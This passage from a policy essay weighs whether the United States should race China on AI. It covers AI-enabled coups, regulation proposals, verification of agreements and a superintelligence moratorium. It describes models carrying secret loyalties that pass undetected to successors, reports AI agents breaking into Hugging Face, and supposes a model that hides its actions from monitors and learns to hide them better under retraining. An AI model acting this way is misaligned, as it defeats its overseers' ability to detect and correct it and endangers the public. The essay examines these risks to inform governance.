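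AI could remove this obstacle. Aschenbrenner fears that machines would replace a dictator's soldiers and police. AI systems could also do the paperwork of officials who might resign. If machines did most of the country's productive work as well, a government could fund itself without taxing workers, and a strike would do it little harm. Katzke and Futerman have the same worry about the United States. They argue that an AI that could defeat any foreign army would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. Those people might be the leaders of a company, the head of a government project or part of the security services.

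Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three routes to such a takeover in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

| Route | How it would work | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally | Rules that AI in government must obey the law and refuse to help with a coup |
| Secret loyalty | Someone at a developer builds a hidden allegiance into models that armies and ministries later adopt | Independent audits of the models and tight security around their training |
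| Exclusive access | A small group has far better AI than anyone else for hacking, planning or designing weapons | Sharing access with other institutions, and telling them what the systems can do |

Secret loyalty is the hardest of the three to rule out, because researchers can't yet read a model's aims from its internal numbers. A hidden allegiance might go undetected until the plotters used it, and a model that helped build its successors might pass the allegiance on to them. The plotters would still run a risk, since a single honest engineer could expose them, but automation reduces the number of engineers who have to know.

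A model that refuses unlawful orders acts as the German officials did in 1920, but somebody has to decide what the model will refuse. Developers want their models to accept correction so that people can fix mistakes, but a usurper who controlled the training could remove the refusals and call it a correction. The safeguard works only if several institutions must agree before anyone changes what the model refuses.

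### What a race does to these safeguards

Nearly all of these protections depend on people outside the project knowing what is happening inside it. A race gives the project a reason to keep them out, because any auditor, congressional committee or allied government with access might leak secrets to China. Katzke and Futerman argue that the process of building a superintelligence in a race would be quick, secret and closed to the public, and so accountable to nobody. Protecting the work from spies would probably also mean centralizing it under one authority, which would make exclusive access official policy.

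An emergency can also justify powers that a president would not otherwise have. The Trump administration issued the order against Anthropic without a vote in Congress. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might have had less to do with foreigners than with the company, which Trump had called "out-of-control" and "Radical Left". The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). When the government lifted the restrictions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

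None of this proves a political motive, and officials may have had good reasons that they couldn't publish. But outsiders had no way to tell, which is the problem with emergency powers. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but objects that this should happen under a law, through an open process based on technical facts. Rendall and colleagues cite a September New York Times report whose headline gives Trump's view that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI. A system that relies only on the president's judgment has no protection against a president who wants to misuse it.

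### The case for an American winner all the same

Defenders of American leadership can accept everything in the last two sections and still want the United States to win. They can argue that a takeover could happen in the United States, whereas in China one party already controls the army, the courts and the press. Katzke and Futerman themselves would rather see the United States dominant than China or Russia, as long as it remains a liberal democracy.

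This reply is stronger than critics of racing usually allow. Suppose again, using invented numbers, that slowing down raises the chance of a Chinese victory from 20 to 50 per cent. Suppose too that the chance of lasting rule by an unchecked few is 80 per cent after a Chinese victory and 10 per cent after a careful American one. If the United States slows down, the total risk is half of 80 plus half of 10, or 45 per cent. If it races, and the secrecy triples the risk from an American victory to 30 per cent, the total is a fifth of 80 plus four-fifths of 30, or 40 per cent. On these numbers, racing is the better choice unless the risk from a hurried American victory exceeds about 36 per cent.

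The result depends heavily on how much slowing down would change China's chance of winning. If it raised that chance only from 20 to 30 per cent, the total risk from slowing down would be 31 per cent, and racing would be clearly worse. The more likely the lead is to survive a modest slowdown, therefore, the more reason there is to worry about power at home rather than about China.

Another reply is that America can race without concentrating development in a single project. Several companies already build frontier models there, and each has an interest in exposing a rival's misconduct. A government that buys from more than one of them is less exposed to a hidden loyalty in any one model. If a faction used one company's AI to attempt a coup, its opponents could use another's to resist. On this view, the Manhattan Trap is an argument against a single project, and the existing competition between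 companies is a safeguard.

I think this is largely right as an argument against centralising the work, but it has limits. The companies protect the public from one another only while they are closely matched, and one might pull far ahead if AI began to improve itself. They also all answer to the same government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI too was asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Competition among many developers spreads power but also tempts them to take less care, so a country that wants to avoid both a takeover and an accident can't simply maximise or minimise the number of companies.

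In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei proposes that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He says no democracy should use it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against its own citizens. He does not rule out fully autonomous weapons and AI strategists, because they have legitimate uses in defence, but he wants strict safeguards on them. He also names AI companies, including his own, as possible threats.

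These limits would block some of the ways a government could do without its citizens' cooperation. They do not resolve the hardest cases, since an army of autonomous weapons built to deter China could also be turned on Americans. They also need someone to enforce them. A company can refuse to supply a government that violates them, but the government may punish the company or buy from a less scrupulous one. Legal limits would be harder to evade than limits in a company's terms of use, but passing a law takes time, and people who think every month counts are unlikely to wait for it.

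### Whether slowing down protects the companies already ahead

The best reason to think that slowing down would spread power is that it would give courts and legislatures time to catch up. The usual charge, though, is that the leading companies want to slow down to keep their positions. A Chinese state newspaper and some American critics have made that charge against Amodei. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that the idea of a race also benefits the people building the technology. Since either position can serve the companies' interests, it is more useful to ask what a particular slowdown would do.

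A leading company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model is hard to explain as an attempt to shut them out. A joint pause by all the leaders is more suspicious, because it preserves their ranking and spares each of them the cost of keeping up with the others. Its effect on everyone else depends on how the limit works. A cap on the size of training runs spreads power by letting companies below it keep growing until they reach it, while a licence that only established companies can get keeps smaller ones where they are.

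Complying with safety rules also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $50 million safety review takes a thousandth of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, and half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as California did in SB 53, but this exempts small companies that build something dangerous cheaply.

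Delaying the release of AI models may protect America's true lead over China, but it also concentrates access at home. Until a model is released, only the company's staff and partners chosen by the company or the government can use its most powerful abilities. Kerry heard foreign diplomats complain that the pre-release review of Mythos was at first open only to Americans. There was a good reason to restrict access, since Mythos could help attackers as well as defenders. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about this kind of exclusive access, and longer delays prolong it.

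A slowdown in training doesn't create the same gap, because the insiders' own models also improve more slowly, but it gives up more of the lead over China. A government that delayed releases instead, to protect that lead, could reduce the danger at home by giving congressional overseers, independent auditors and allied safety institutes access to the unreleased models. Each of them would be another possible source of leaks, so keeping power divided would mean giving up some of the lead.

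## Policies the argument supports and rules out

A country that leads in AI can give up part of its lead to allow outside oversight or to take time to make its models safer. Whether the United States should do so depends on which of the four premises are true. Most American proposals are versions of five policies. A moratorium has two rows in the table below because a halt by one country needs a different defence from a halt by several.

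| Policy | Premises its supporters can accept | Premises they have to deny |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed with few rules | All four | None |
| Pacing within the American lead | Replacement, leadership, comparison | Speed |
| American regulation without waiting for China | Replacement, leadership | Speed or comparison |
| An agreement with China to slow down | All four | None |
| A moratorium on superintelligence, by agreement | All four | None |
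| A moratorium on superintelligence, in the United States alone | Speed | At least one of the other three |

Someone who accepts every premise can still support an agreement with China, because the premises describe what happens if the United States slows down and others don't. If both countries slow down equally, neither overtakes the other. The argument is therefore strongest against an indefinite American halt. It counts against pacing and regulation only if they would shrink the lead by more than the country can spare, and some rules, such as a duty to report accidents, cause hardly any delay.

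### Full speed with few rules

Trump comes closest to the first policy, though his public position shifted during the autumn. Before his September summit with Xi, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that after the two met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He ruled out anything that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also said in November that he doesn't mind guardrails but fears a "deep second position".

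A modest slowdown, such as a few months of extra testing, could hardly put the United States a year behind China. To fall that far from a six-month lead, it would have to lose 18 months of progress relative to China. Trump's worry is a good reason to reject a long halt by one country, but not to reject a modest slowdown.

Bessent has a more specific defence of speed. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and that the best protection is for American companies to stay at the frontier. The first claim is wrong, since OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The second is reasonable, because defenders benefit from having the better model, but it only supports staying ahead, which a country can do without going as fast as possible.

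On September 29 the administration announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines that the White House announced on December 3. By the end of December each company is to set up an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will keep models from getting into systems in unexpected ways. By the end of January each is to have minimum internal standards, and an independent committee of its board is to meet to review compliance. Controls like these might have caught the Hugging Face attack earlier. But the Accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development, and companies can ignore their auditors without breaking the law.

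### Pacing within the lead

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its promises, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance, while keeping export controls on chips. He calls the goal "pacing the frontier", a phrase he links to an open letter of the same name.

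Anthropic took the first step alone. The second is legally awkward because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026), written by three lawyers, advises companies on reducing that risk. A law that imposed the same limits on everyone would avoid the problem.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much pacing is happening. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two stronger models in November. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management for research, replied to such complaints that "we called for pacing, not pausing". Anthropic has since paused general releases of new frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic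 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the evaluators at METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At double its old speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times its previous annual progress, so a delay can be costly to a company and still leave the frontier moving faster than before.

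OpenAI would set limits by capability rather than by time. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower.

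Perplexity is easy to measure and leaves less room for dispute than a judgment that a model is "safe". But it mostly reflects pre-training, and post-training can make a model far better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI would also use other tests, and would have to rely mostly on those. The company also complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Published thresholds would help even if nobody enforced them.

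### American rules that don't wait for China

In June Amodei asked for mandatory testing of advanced models for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes that this went further than Trump's executive order on AI. In a November essay he asked for more, setting out five principles for a federal law that would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News gives the fullest account of these principles.

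1. Companies assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or licensed outsiders test and audit the models. If the risk to society is unacceptable, the authorities can block a release, or stop training and internal use.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
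4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the agency can extend the wait.
5. A model that reaches a given level of capability has to meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities can stop its training or use.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself. Freedom Bunker objects that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of up to 90 days would use up much of any company's lead. If the rule bound all of them, it would not do much to their order. It would also cost less than 90 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research $k$ times as fast as the old one does. A wait of $w$ months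 then delays the next generation by

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

A wait of two and a half months would set research back by half a month if the new model speeds up research by a quarter, by a month and a quarter if it doubles the speed, and by two months if it multiplies the speed by five. The rule therefore delays research little while AI is only a modest help and delays it more as AI takes over the research, which is when Amodei wants people to have time to study it.

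But the delay recurs with every generation. At a month and a quarter each, the delays would use up a six-month lead in just under five generations if nothing slowed China down. That might take about three years if a generation lasts about seven months, and less if generations come faster.

Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can add to, and he wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the states have led AI regulation so far, and that calls for new restrictions are growing as power shifts in Washington. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump will still be president, so a strict law would need his signature or enough votes to override a veto.

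Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, says that Amodei's plan discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. He adds that when rules are written around the largest companies, those companies get to shape the rules. His first point is hard to dismiss after the June order against Anthropic, which came without public evidence. A law could require the agency to give reasons and let companies appeal, and Amodei does ask for clear procedures.

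Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, thinks the plan may be too weak. The major developers already test their models, and he asks how the tests would be enforced. A company that wants to game a risk report probably can. He also says that companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect and the arrangement is expensive and annoying. Access matters more than the wording of any law, since nearly every proposal relies on outsiders being able to see what the companies are doing.

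None of these rules would bind a Chinese developer. Amodei answers that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down. He supports three bills on export controls, including the Chip Security Act, which would make companies fit exported AI chips with a way to check their location. His plan assumes that the export controls work, but the rules would make the country safer even if the controls failed, because an American model that escaped its developer's control would do damage regardless of China's progress.

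### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The U.S. and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After the summit that month, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for each country to alert the other to serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what either side would have to disclose.

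Bessent gave some idea of the agenda in a speech in New York on November 10. He expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer.

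The understanding leaves many details unsettled. Bessent said that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved, but did not say what counts as major. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A person with ten seconds to approve a strike may have little control over the decision despite being involved in it.

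Bessent did not commit to slowing development. He told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on chips and rented computing power three days before the Shenzhen meeting. News reports up to early December mention no further step between the two countries.

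The agreements are still worth having, because an alert could keep one government from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other, and officials who have compared testing methods will find it easier to discuss limits later. But the agreements are weak evidence that China would accept a slowdown, because neither side has given up anything it wanted. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites Trump's claim that both leaders want regulation. The best way to test that claim would be to propose a limit that would require both countries to give up something they want.

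### What it would take to verify an agreement

An agreement to slow down would need inspections, which the 1972 treaty on biological weapons lacked. Proposals usually start with chips, because training a frontier model requires a great many of them and they are easier to find than software.

Counting new chips is the most practical part. Few factories can make the advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is. The Chinese factories that supply Huawei would have to admit inspectors too.

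Chips already in use are harder to count. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 13 clusters of 100,000 chips each. An agreement might therefore have to begin with an amnesty for owners who declare smuggled chips.

A large data centre is difficult to hide. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, and servers and cooling roughly double that, so a cluster of 100,000 needs around 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but they can't see what the chips are doing. Inspectors would have to go inside to check, and both governments would worry that they were spies. A developer could also spread the work over several smaller sites, though this would be less efficient.

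Monitoring the training itself is the hardest part. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are working on. The developer keeps records of its training, and inspectors check that the records account for the snapshots on a random sample of chips. The sample can be small. If a forbidden project uses a fraction $f$ of the declared chips, the chance that a sample of $n$ includes at least one of them is

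$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 5 per cent of the chips are being used to break the rules, a sample of 100 has a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The size of the country's total stock makes almost no difference. But the calculation covers only declared chips, and it assumes that the snapshots are genuine. Both countries would have to trust the hardware, and neither will readily trust chips that the other designed.

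Training methods have also changed since 2023. Reinforcement learning uses chips in much the same way as answering customers does, so inspectors who measured only chip activity might not be able to tell the two apart. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years, so a fixed limit on chips would gradually stop working.

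The United States and China could start checking on each other now with satellite images, declarations of large data centres, records of chip production and visits to a few agreed sites. American companies could let evaluators confirm that they were keeping to a promised pace, and Amodei calls this the key step for making such promises verifiable. China has no comparable arrangement with outsiders, although anyone can test its open-weight models. Nobody can yet prove that a country has no secret project, or tell from outside how good an unreleased model is.

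A short slowdown requires less verification than a permanent ban. Inspectors have to catch a violation before it gives the violator an advantage, so if a secret project would take a year to overtake the other side, they have a year to find it. A permanent ban would need checks that kept working for decades as chips and algorithms improved.

### A moratorium on superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and there is strong public support for doing it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, were among the first to sign. The statement does not say who would enforce the ban or what would happen if a country refused to join.

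Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, has called for broader restrictions. In November Alexandr Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, published an essay on the danger of losing control to superintelligence. VOA reports that Ansari reposted it and wrote that Congress should rein in the frontier companies, urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027".

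A pause on advanced AI would stop work that companies are doing today, and Chinese companies are doing the same kind of work a few months behind, so the replacement premise is strongest against a pause. A ban on superintelligence alone would let companies keep selling and improving ordinary models, so America would lose less of its present lead. China's refusal to join would also matter less if the Chinese government isn't trying to build superintelligence, and its published plans suggest that it isn't. But an American ban might change those plans by giving China the chance to build it first.

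The main practical problem is deciding where ordinary improvement ends. Developers don't know in advance exactly what a training run will produce, so a ban would need a cautious limit on compute or measured ability, well below superintelligence. A lower limit would forbid more useful work. OpenAI's thresholds raise the same difficulty. The company partly agrees with the moratorium's supporters when it says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

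### A control failure with China six months behind

Suppose an American company finds that its newest model hides some of its actions from the people monitoring it, and that retraining only teaches it to hide them better. The company thinks a fix will take three months but isn't sure. A Chinese developer is six months behind and shows no sign of stopping.

Under a **full speed** policy, the company decides for itself what to do. A defender can fairly say that it has every reason to repair the model, since customers don't want one that deceives them. But customers may not notice a hidden flaw for a long time, and with American rivals a few weeks behind, the company would be tempted to work around it. Suppose a three-month halt raised the chance of China overtaking the United States by ten percentage points. By the earlier inequality, carrying on would be right only if the flaw added less than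 a tenth of the harm of being overtaken. Someone who fears a Chinese lead because the technology is so powerful would find it hard to believe that an uncontrolled version poses so little risk.

Pacing works well if the repair takes three months, as the company estimates. That would leave a lead of three months if Chinese companies kept up their usual rate of progress, or about four and a half if their progress depends on American models as much as the earlier estimate suggests. If the repair took a year, the whole lead would be gone in either case. The company would then have to choose between staying stopped and using a model it couldn't trust. Amodei has promised to stop if he comes to believe that AI can't be built safely, but he might never come to believe it if the repair always seemed three months away.

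Under Amodei's proposed law, the company would have to report the failure if it counted as a serious incident. The agency could stop internal use of the model and extend the waiting period. It could also make other American companies check their own models for the same flaw, which voluntary pacing can't do. This is the main advantage of regulation here, because those companies would probably run into the flaw long before the Chinese developer did. An agency that was too slow or too cautious could lose some of the American lead, and it would need staff who understood the problem at least as well as the company did.

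**A moratorium.** A ban on superintelligence might not cover this model, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from superintelligent. A general pause like Ansari's would cover it and give researchers as long as they needed. But if only the United States paused, the Chinese developer would reach the same level in six months to a year, perhaps with the same flaw and nobody looking for it.

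An agreement that limited both countries would work best here, but they would want different terms. Beijing would prefer that both stop at the same level of capability, since China could keep going until it reached that level and the American lead would disappear. Washington would prefer that each country stop where it was, which would preserve that lead. They might settle on a common limit approached more slowly, but they would need to negotiate that before the emergency.

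For now there is only the incident channel, which the United States could use to warn China. Nothing obliges the United States to send a warning or China to act on one, and Chinese officials might suspect that a warning was a trick to slow them down. The Americans could reduce that suspicion by sending a test for the flaw that Chinese developers could run on their own models. They could do this without explaining how the American model was built. The United States would give up little of its lead, and the Chinese developer would have about six months to use the test.
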